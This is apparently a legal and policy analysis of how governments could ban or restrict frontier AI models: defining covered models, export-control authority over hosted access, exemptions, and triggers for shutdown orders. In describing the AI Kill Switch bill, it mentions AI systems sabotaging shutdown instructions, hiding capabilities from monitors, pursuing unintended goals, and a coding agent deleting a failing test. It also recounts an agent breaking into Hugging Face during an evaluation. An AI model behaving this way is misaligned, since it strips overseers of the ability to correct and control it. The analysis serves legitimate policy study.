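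Two gaps remain. A copy distilled before the order stays legal until the Secretary names it. The bill also doesn't define "a substantial part" of the training data, so it's unclear whether 1% would count, or 20%. AI-written text is now so common online that a developer may train on some of Fable's answers without knowing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a more remote case, in which one model discovers a better design and a developer uses that design to train another. The second model's abilities would come from the first, but it wouldn't have trained on the first model's outputs, so the bill's rule wouldn't cover it.

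EU law distinguishes original from modified models for a different purpose, which is to decide who owes a provider's duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model of 10^26 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^25, or $46 million in the example above. Few modifiers will spend that much. This test would work poorly for a use ban, because fine-tuning can strip out a model's refusals, and so make it much more dangerous, with a minute fraction of that computing.

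### Bans by person, place, purpose and capability

An order also has to describe what people may not do with the model. The FRONTIER bill allows a total suspension, or one limited by who uses the model, what they use it for, or how they access it.

| Limit | Example | Fact that decides a case | Harmless use it may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Foreign nationals, in the June order | The user's nationality | A Canadian engineer fixing Anthropic's own code |
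| Place | Destinations abroad, in the June order | Where the user is | An American working from Paris |
| Purpose | Inferring employees' emotions, in the EU AI Act | Why the user wants the answer | Little, if the user is honest |
| Capability | Help with cyberattacks, in Fable's own filters | What the request asks the model to do | A company looking for flaws in its own software |

Limits on who can use a model and where are easy to write but crude, because they don't depend on what the user does with it. The June order, for example, applied equally to a hospital in Toronto and a criminal gang.

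The purposes prohibited by Article 5 of the EU AI Act include inferring people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Suppose an employer gives a general-purpose model video of its drivers and asks which of them seem distressed. This is illegal if the employer wants to rate their attitude, but the safety exception may apply if it wants to stop somebody from driving in a dangerous state. The model, video and question could be the same in both cases, so a host that saw only the request couldn't tell them apart.

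Purpose-based rules leave the model's other uses alone, but Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing about AI regulation generally, argue that they can be as burdensome as rules about models, and often more so. Every business that adopts the technology has to work out whether its own use is permitted, and some will decide not to adopt it. How far this objection applies to a use ban depends on how many purposes the ban lists and how precisely it defines them. A single narrow purpose creates little work for a company whose business is far removed from it, while a vague one, such as "harmful cyber activity", would lead every software firm to seek legal advice.

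Amendments to the Act in 2026 added prohibitions that depend more on what the system produces. They ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A host can look for such material in the output without knowing the user's motives, although an intimate image doesn't show whether the person depicted consented.

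Capability limits have the same advantage but interfere more with harmless use. An attacker looking for a flaw and an owner trying to repair it may send the same request, word for word. Fable's new classifier blocks routine debugging more often than the old one did, and a legal ban on the same capability would probably have a similar effect, because a company facing penalties would set its filters cautiously.

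### Placing on the market, deployment and use

Article 5 usually prohibits three acts together: placing a system on the market, putting it into service, and using it. The prohibition on use matters most for a model already in service. The other two acts cover only the first supply of a system, so prohibiting those alone might let existing customers keep using it. A prohibition on use applies to each new request, and to the user as well as the supplier. The Act prohibits police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with exceptions, but does not prohibit its sale.

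These prohibitions apply to systems rather than the models inside them, so the EU bans using Claude to infer employees' emotions but does not ban Claude itself.

The FRONTIER bill uses the narrower verb "deploy", which means making a model available to a third party, in interstate or foreign commerce, for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This is something a supplier does, and the bill's suspensions concern only what the developer does with its model. As with withdrawal and recall, the difference between deploying and using a model matters mainly for downloaded weights, which a customer can keep running without deploying anything.

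The term "deployment" also leaves out the developer's internal use, which may be the riskiest. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how companies run internal versions that comply with any request, because the users are employees and safeguards get in the way of research. Such a model may also have permission to change code or start training runs, which no outside customer would get. A ban that covers only outside use could therefore leave the least restrained copies running.

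There is a case for letting a developer keep running a banned model, because it needs to do so to find out what went wrong. Anthropic, for example, could hardly have checked a new classifier against Amazon's technique without a working copy of Fable. The June order allowed for this only by accident, because it barred Anthropic's foreign staff but not its American staff.

Kwon and Casper compare how laws and bills from 2025 treat internal use. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment has no effect on a model that stays in that custody. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, also define deployment by third-party access, but they separately require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and report on them every quarter.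 Part of this duty applies when a company uses a model "extensively" inside, a term neither statute defines. The lack of a definition may be tolerable for a reporting duty, but under a ban with daily fines, a company would have to know whether use by forty engineers is extensive, or only use by four hundred.

Under the EU AI Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's "own use", which Kwon and Casper read as covering internal deployment. The rules on general-purpose models refer only to placing on the market. But under a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the Act), a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A developer that connects its model to its own code and tools has probably met this condition. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper doubt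 that this exemption covers a system that speeds up commercial model development, but acknowledge that the boundaries are untested.

The FRONTIER bill deals with the problem most directly by letting an order suspend development, deployment and internal use. It doesn't define internal use, so a contractor working on site at a laboratory might be an internal user or a third party. The distinction doesn't matter if the order covers both. The list omits storage, although the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes it, so the Secretary would have no clear power to order a company to delete weights that somebody might steal.

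### Exemptions for testing, defence and essential services

Testing is the exemption with the best justification, because showing that a model has become safe requires running it. Under the FRONTIER bill, giving a third party access for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating the model isn't deployment, so outside testers could continue during a ban that covers only deployment. If the order also covers internal use, the developer's own tests have no such protection. A company might also stretch the phrase "primary purpose" by describing ten thousand customers as participants in an evaluation. Project Glasswing would not qualify on its stated terms, because its members use Mythos to examine their own software rather than to evaluate the model.

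An exemption for tests can also exclude accidents that begin during a test. Two days before Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch bill, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, during an internal evaluation. The bill covers incidents only when they occur outside red-teaming (adversarial testing) or other structured tests. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. The government could answer the first point, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and an agent inside another company's servers is no longer in one, but the second point looks harder to answer.

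The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The FRONTIER bill has no such exemption, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity. The danger posed by a lawful Pentagon programme therefore could not justify an order. But if the Secretary suspended a model because criminals were misusing it, the Pentagon would also lose access unless the order exempted it.

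Neither US bill exempts hospitals, power companies or other essential services. The Kill Switch bill directs the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the shutdown rules, and suggests moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the system. The FRONTIER bill requires each order to include a timeline for compliance, which would let the Secretary give some users longer than others. Such a temporary exemption seems better than a permanent one. A hospital that loses its model overnight may harm patients, but one that can keep a dangerous model indefinitely has no reason to replace it and becomes an obvious target for attackers seeking access to it.

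### A draft clause and three borderline uses

A short clause in an order against a single model might combine these elements as follows. The clause leaves open who is bound and what finding justifies the order.

> No one bound by this order may run a covered model, for customers or for themselves, unless the safeguards in Annex A are active. A covered model is (a) the model whose weights match the hash in Annex B, under any name; (b) any model made by altering those weights or combining them with others; and (c) any model whose training continues after the date of this order and draws mainly on answers from a model in (a) or (b). This ban does not apply to tests of a covered model's abilities or safeguards on systems cut off from outside networks. Until the date in Annex C, it also does not apply to the services listed there, whose sudden loss would endanger life.

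Suppose the order covers the weights behind Fable and Mythos, and Annex A requires Fable's new classifier. A bank's security team is using Mythos 5, without the classifier, to look for flaws in the bank's own payment software. The clause would stop this work because the weights match, the safeguard is missing, and the team is testing its software rather than the model. Yet this is probably one of the most valuable uses of Mythos. An exemption for "defensive" work would let the bank continue, but an attacker could claim the same purpose. Lutnick's solution of 26 June, a list of approved organisations, is less elegant but easier to apply. The drafter could add such a list as a further annex.

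In the second case, an Anthropic engineer leaves an unguarded copy running overnight to write and solve programming exercises, which will become training data for the next Claude. Paragraph 1 applies to a company's own use, so this too has to stop. Anthropic might call it a test, since the exercises reveal what the model can do. The drafter should prevent this by adding that nobody may use the results to train another model. But this would also prevent Anthropic from training a better classifier on examples of successful jailbreaks, which is how it might hope to satisfy Annex A. The added sentence would need an exception for safeguards, and people would then argue about whether a more cautious Claude is a safeguard.

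The third case is an insurer halfway through training a small model to sort claims, mainly on answers from Fable, when the order arrives. If the insurer continues, paragraph 2(c) covers the finished model, and the insurer may not run it without a classifier that belongs to Anthropic. If it had finished training a day earlier, it could use the model freely. Neither result depends much on how dangerous the model is, since a model that sorts claims is unlikely to hack into computer systems. A compute threshold wouldn't separate this model from a dangerous copy, because both may be small. A capability test would separate them if paragraph 2(c) applied only to models that come close to the banned one on a named test of hacking skill. But someone would have to test every model trained this way, and the insurer wouldn't know whether it could use its model until that model had been tested.

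## Whether access to a hosted model counts as an export

An order banning a model needs a legal basis, however well it defines the model. In June 2026 the US government used export control law, which was developed for goods, blueprints and software leaving the country. A Fable customer receives only text in reply to her question. If that exchange isn't an export, the Commerce Department had no authority to demand a licence for it, and the order of 12 June had no legal basis for most of the people it covered.

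### How US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its main power over civilian exports that could also have military uses. The department's export-control office, BIS, applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover physical goods, software, and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use another item.

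BIS can put an item on a control list and specify the destinations for which exporters need a licence. It can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of who might receive it or what they might do with it. An "is informed" letter, like the one Lutnick sent Anthropic, uses this second method and takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly against chip sales to China, naming particular customers that might be involved with weapons of mass destruction. Public restrictions often followed. Lutnick's letter named no customer, and National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the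 government publishes its rules.

A licence requirement applies only to certain acts, such as sending an item abroad. The deemed-export rule, which brought Anthropic's own foreign staff under the order, adds the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The release is treated as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

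Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulations define a foreign person to include companies incorporated abroad as well as individuals, but not lawful permanent residents of the United States. The order was therefore slightly narrower than Anthropic's description of it as a ban on "any foreign national". A French citizen with a green card, for example, could legally have kept using Fable.

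### The two grounds in the June letter

Mayer Brown identifies two provisions that Lutnick relied on. The first is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a part of the 2018 Act that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It suits a worldwide order fairly well because it depends on the technology's importance rather than on who receives it. Commerce could plausibly say that a model with Mythos's hacking capabilities qualifies. But the power to control a technology's export doesn't settle whether giving someone access to a hosted model is an export.

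The second provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review calls Lutnick's use of this provision odd, because he applied a rule about military intelligence in certain countries to every foreign person and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses Fable would serve. Mayer Brown is more sympathetic on the facts, since public reports of the models' offensive abilities give BIS some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for applying these grounds to every foreigner regardless of country or purpose.

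The order's breadth may be defensible because a Chinese intelligence officer might use an account that somebody else had opened in Toronto rather than sign up under his own name, and Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he referred to "diversion risks", which is the language of this provision. But the officer could just as easily use an account that an American had opened, and the order didn't cover Americans. Export law gives Commerce little power over what Americans do with a product at home, so this gap may reflect the law's limits more than what officials feared. Still, the gap weakens the argument that only a ban on all foreigners would have kept the models from Chinese intelligence.

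### Controlling the weights

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things an export control on a model might cover: its weights, the dangerous content it can produce, and any access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best because they are a file that someone can copy and carry abroad. BIS has controlled them before, at least on paper, under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule created a list entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The entry exempted published weights, as well as closed models trained with less compute than the most powerful published one, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. BIS believed at the time that no existing model met the test.

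The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and BIS never enforced it. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS did not formally remove the entry until 19 November 2026, so it was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. He relied on other provisions and required a licence for the models, without singling out their weights. Mayer Brown believe this was the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, so the word was not written with products like Claude in mind.

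A control on the weights would have been easier to defend, but it would have stopped very few customers, because the weights stay on the server when, for example, a bank in Paris sends a prompt. It would have most affected Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the weights directly. Rozenshtein warns that restricting them could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and in the longer run make it harder for American laboratories to hire abroad.

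Such a control would also affect a host that wanted to copy the weights to a data centre in Frankfurt, which would be an export in the ordinary sense. The host could probably avoid the control by serving its German customers from Virginia. Those customers could still use the model, though replies might be slightly slower.

### Controlling the outputs

Users of a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, because the law's definition includes information necessary for the development or use of other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. If Fable wrote working cyberattack code for a user in Paris, Anthropic might need a licence to send it, though it wouldn't need one for ordinary answers such as recipes.

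This theory avoids the argument over release, since nobody doubts that the user has received the answer. But it covers only particular answers, while Lutnick restricted two whole models. He also didn't identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone to develop, produce or use. Mayer Brown add that the regulations use "required" where the statute uses "necessary", so government lawyers would have to show that a given answer met the regulations' wording as well as the statute's.

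To ban all of the model's answers because some are dangerous, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too unreliable to separate the dangerous answers from the safe ones. Rozenshtein accepts that this could justify a precautionary ban, but only if the facts supported it, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about those facts. A ban also faces a legal difficulty, because the answers a customer might have received don't exist yet when she loses access. Harvard Law Review argues that Commerce would therefore be controlling potential access to them, which BIS has said is not a release.

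The theory would better support a narrower order barring Anthropic from sending attack code to foreign persons without a licence. A company would comply with such an order by using a classifier, and Fable did return on 1 July with a new one. Mayer Brown allows that the June letter could be read this way, with BIS seeking to address the models' offensive outputs and not claiming authority over AI models in general.

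### Controlling access itself

On its face, the letter treated remote use of a model as a release of that model. BIS had taken the opposite approach to cloud services. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as outside export control as long as the customer received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies widely rely on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June. BIS gave similar advice about renting out computing power, reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

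That reasoning closely fits a hosted model, because Anthropic's customer uses a machine somewhere else and gets the result of a calculation. Commerce may revise its old guidance, but Lutnick did not explain in his letter to Anthropic why Fable should be treated differently.

BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that a "release" has to reveal the technology. A brief look at an item isn't necessarily enough, and neither is "theoretical or potential access". Someone typing questions into Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review says it is a considerable stretch to call this a release, and concludes that without a release, Commerce had no authority over foreign nationals using the models inside the United States.

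Commerce's most promising reply is distillation, in which a foreign laboratory would train its own model on Fable's answers. With enough answers, it could reproduce some of Fable's abilities without obtaining the weights. Anthropic would find this hard to dismiss because it has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract its models' abilities this way.

Harvard Law Review addresses distillation by comparing hosted models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and machines run object code, which people mostly can't. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the Review argues, answering a prompt shouldn't count as a release just because the answers could be used to distill the model.

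The comparison is good but incomplete. The exclusion concerns people inside the United States, so it is less help to a customer in Paris, who has to rely on the advisory opinions. Distillation might also turn out to be much easier than reconstructing source code, which would give a regulator reason to treat it more strictly. But distillation takes a very large number of questions, so concern about it could justify limiting how many a customer, or a group of customers acting together, may ask, though it is a poor reason to require a Canadian engineer to get a licence before asking one.

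The exception for published software creates a further problem for Commerce. Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes software that has circulated widely, and Harvard Law Review thinks this gives Anthropic a plausible way out. At first sight it shouldn't, because Anthropic sold answers and kept the weights secret, which is nearly the opposite of publishing. But suppose Commerce is right that giving someone access to Fable releases it. Then Anthropic had already released Fable to the general public for three days, and could argue that it had published the model. If Commerce replied that those customers received nothing they could pass on, it would be conceding most of the case against calling access a release. (The argument wouldn't help with Mythos, which only selected partners could use.)

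Rozenshtein finds the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face, but says it is "far from clear" that remote use is an export. Under the published rules and guidance, the critics have the better argument about access. Commerce's strongest argument concerns particular dangerous outputs, and it doesn't easily justify banning all use by all foreigners.

### The Remote Access Security Act and the November chip rule

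The US House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, five months before the order. The bill would amend the 2018 Act to let BIS regulate remote access to items it controls. Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought BIS needed more authority to do this. Lutnick seems to assume in his letter that BIS already had that authority.

A vote by one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt rather than to create a new power. BIS's own conduct is harder for the government to explain, because according to WilmerHale, BIS had advocated for the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed a change in the statute. The bill had not become law by 18 November and will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first.

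Enacting the bill would largely remove the argument over release for users abroad, but it might not be enough to support another order like the one in June. The outgoing Congress described the bill's purpose as restricting access by "foreign adversaries", which doesn't obviously include a hospital in Toronto. BIS would still have to show that the model was an item under its control.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted without the bill, though on chips rather than models. Its interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and concerns overseas data centres that rent computing power to companies from China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to such a centre if they know that it provides these companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

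This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100's 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers make 16,000 units, so the limit is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

BIS attached the licence requirement to the chips, so it didn't have to call remote access an export. It treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer of the hardware. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore need a licence for chips it already has if it takes on a large Chinese customer. WilmerHale doubt that the statute authorises all of this, while BIS claims that some of it was already law. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) ridicules the suggestion that a 2023 rule had covered rented computing all along, when companies had built a regional industry on the belief that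 it didn't.

The November rule affects hosted models only indirectly. In the rule's introduction, BIS tells exporters to consider whether a data centre's customer is "providing SI models" to a company from one of the restricted places (SI stands for super intelligence, the rule's term for advanced AI). A Singaporean firm that rents chips and uses them to serve a model to a Chinese company could bring the data centre under the rule. The rule is not aimed at Anthropic's customers in Paris and Toronto.

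The same rule deleted ECCN 4E091, a control list entry for model weights. To stop a hosted model under export law now, the government would probably have to send another private letter and face the same objections. Mayer Brown suggests a more open method, in which BIS would decide which technical features concern it and publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category on the list. Developers would then know in advance which models might need a licence, but the control wouldn't settle whether answering a prompt is an export.

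### Sanctions as an alternative

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control runs most US sanctions under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That law extends well beyond exports to foreign exchange and dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest. The Russia sanctions already restrict some cloud-based services. Treasury could therefore restrict a service itself, without having to show that a customer had received any technology.

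A ban based on sanctions law would run into other limits. The Berman Amendment, 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), forbids using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to control "informational materials". The export regulations offer only part of this protection, through their exception for published software. Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. The government could try to use an existing emergency order about foreign threats to American information technology, but that order was written for imports and requires agencies to identify particular adversaries. Harvard Law Review considers sanctions law an even shakier basis than export control.

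It is uncertain whether the Berman Amendment would protect Fable. Its answers are text, and according to a Harvard Law Review essay, both the answers and the model are arguably informational materials. But the essay also describes Treasury's exception as one for preexisting materials. Fable writes each answer after a foreign customer asks for it, unlike a novel that exists before it is ordered. This timing makes it hard for Commerce to treat future answers as released technology, but it would count against the customer under the Berman Amendment.

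### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, raised these arguments in a lawsuit filed on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. Some of its software developers are Canadians working from Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded both the 2018 Act and the emergency-powers Act. It also made the informational-materials argument.

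Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", arguing that a company in such a fast-moving field can't make up the time it loses without the best model. It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary order to stop the government from enforcing it, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. On the day Legion sued, Anthropic repeated that it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

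The government never had to answer these claims in full. It might have argued that the order didn't prevent an American company from using Fable in San Jose, and that Anthropic had chosen to switch the model off for everyone. Legion had a more direct complaint about its developers in Canada, because the order did cover them. Since they worked abroad, that complaint depended less on the deemed-export rule than on whether remote use from another country is an export at all.

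Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and the company voluntarily dropped its claims, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether Commerce had the power it used. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had told reporters that he sued because of the precedent. He asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

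## Who can order a ban and on what evidence

Rothrock asks what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI. The answer depends largely on the trigger, which is the event or finding that allows someone to order a ban. If a law requires ten deaths, officials will find the power hard to abuse but may get it too late. A law that requires a threat to national security lets them act early, but they can also apply those words to almost any capable model.

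The laws, bills and informal practices of 2025 and 2026 rely on five kinds of trigger, with two versions of the one based on risk:

| Trigger | Example | Who decides | Finding required | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident that has happened | AI Kill Switch bill | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | The company's own report |
| Assessed risk | FRONTIER bill | Commerce Secretary | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Reports from developers and licensed assessors |
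| Assessed risk | EU AI Act | European Commission | For mitigation, a serious and substantiated concern | Evaluation by the Commission's AI Office |
| National-security discretion | Letter of 12 June | Commerce Secretary | Broad grounds, such as a risk of foreign military-intelligence use | Undisclosed |
| Breach of a legal duty | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation bill | Nobody, since the bar is automatic | The developer has not taken part in federal testing | Energy Department records |
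| Developer's own decision | Staged release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | None | Unpublished |

### Incidents that have already happened

The US House of Representatives' AI Kill Switch bill lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, or something milder, after determining that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can veto the order. Any of these counts as a covered incident if it happens outside structured testing:

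- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

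Only the item about deaths and damage requires any harm, although Tom's Hardware described the Secretary's power as one to act when a model causes catastrophic harm. The loss-of-control item has no minimum severity. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to fix a program that fails a test, and the agent deletes the test. On a literal reading, the agent has pursued a goal that nobody intended, and the Secretary could act. The main safeguard is that the Secretary's response must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should rule out shutting down a model over a deleted test.

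The harm thresholds are stricter, but they are awkward to apply in an emergency. An agent that corrupted the accounts of 2,000 businesses and cost each $50,000 would reach $100 million, but adding up the losses might take weeks. Deaths are quicker to count but harder to attribute. If a model suggests the wrong dose of a drug and a pharmacist doesn't check it, the developer will argue that the pharmacist caused the deaths.

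Most of the evidence would come from the company subject to the order. It must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, although the Secretary can also issue subpoenas and investigate. Relying on the company is a weakness when a model hides something from its monitors, because only the people who run the monitors are likely to notice.

### Risks that somebody has assessed

Section 8 of the US House of Representatives' FRONTIER bill lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, or the model's deployment or internal use, on finding that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary can act before an incident occurs.

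The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

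The word "imminent" adds less than a reader would expect, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The risk has to be present or impending, but the harm does not. If a model might help somebody build a weapon in three years, that risk arguably exists today. On this reading, the Secretary could act against any model with a catastrophic risk, and "imminent" would have no effect. A court might resist an interpretation that makes a word in the statute redundant, but the sponsors could avoid the argument by requiring that the harm be likely within a stated period.

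The Secretary would normally issue a provisional order and then a final one. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, with no technical assessment. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. A final order needs a written finding that gives its factual basis and main reasons. It must also include a technical assessment, but only if the department has published methods that bear on the finding. Section 8 doesn't require the department to publish any, so the Secretary could avoid preparing an assessment by leaving the methods unpublished.

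The FRONTIER bill is stronger on its sources of evidence. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and members of the public can also report them. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. If the organisation decides that inadequate safeguards have created an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. In June, by contrast, the report that set off the crisis came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and hosted its models.

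Smaller developers don't have to hire an assessor, so the Secretary could suspend a model that no licensed assessor had examined. An assessor judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, while the Secretary's finding concerns only the risk. An assessor would therefore have to consider the security specialists' argument that banning Fable hurt defenders more than attackers, but the Secretary could ignore it.

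The EU AI Act divides the work among more bodies. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Under Article 92, the AI Office can then evaluate the model, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can demand access through an API or to the source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. (It is a request in name only, since the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.)

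This sequence puts technical evidence before the decision, but Article 93, read literally, requires a more specific finding to request mitigation measures, such as a better filter, than to take a model off the market. The Commission may request mitigation when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The separate provision on restriction and recall has only the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". EU courts require measures to be proportionate, so a provider could probably insist on at least as much evidence for a recall as for mitigation.

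### National-security discretion

Lutnick's letter of 12 June rested on export law, which let him act without publishing a finding. At a House hearing in July, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Under Secretary Kessler whether BIS, the export-control office he heads, had done its own analysis. Kessler didn't produce an assessment and, according to S&P Global, replied that this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

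Anthropic says that researchers at the same centre tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The two accounts can be reconciled if the centre tested the safeguards after the order, or if it considered them strong but still thought the remaining risk too high for a model with Mythos's abilities. Unless somebody publishes the assessment, the public can't tell whether the department followed its testers' advice.

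Kessler also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter, and said that no such review was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. If Anthropic had applied for a licence for one Canadian engineer, the application could have received more scrutiny across government than the decision to require licences for every foreign person, inside or outside the United States.

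Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which seemed to take a gentler approach. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners together with officials. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models.

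Section 3(c) says only that the new scheme creates no power to require a licence, though many developers would have understood it to mean that the government wouldn't require one. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including Commerce's power over exports. It also says that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so Anthropic couldn't have relied on section 3(c) to sue. The disclaimer in section 3(c) also refers to "new" models, so it is arguable whether it covers one already on sale.

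The executive order also gives the technical decision to one agency, while another has the power to restrict a model. The NSA director designates models, but a designation does not restrict anyone. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who signed the letter restricting two models, has only a consulting role in the scheme. The agencies had until 1 August to set up the test, so Lutnick may have had no agreed benchmark to apply on 12 June.

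### Breach of a legal duty

A law can also bar deployment automatically when a developer fails to meet a requirement. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a US Senate bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a testing programme at the Energy Department and, on request, to hand over materials such as code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a system without meeting these duties. The bill will lapse on 3 January, along with the House bills, unless Congress passes it.

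The ban would apply to models already in service as well as new ones, because the Senate bill defines deployment to include providing access outside the developer's custody. If the department asked for Fable's weights and Anthropic refused, Anthropic would arguably have to stop serving customers until it handed them over. The department wouldn't have to find that the model was dangerous.

But a bad test result has no such effect. The programme must test systems against jailbreaks at least as good as those that attackers use, and it could well find what Amazon found. The department would then write a report with recommendations, and the developer could keep selling the model. Yet a developer that missed the programme would have to stop, even if its model were harmless. This fits the bill's stated purpose of collecting evidence for Congress, but it makes the bar a poor tool against a model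 that the tests show to be dangerous.

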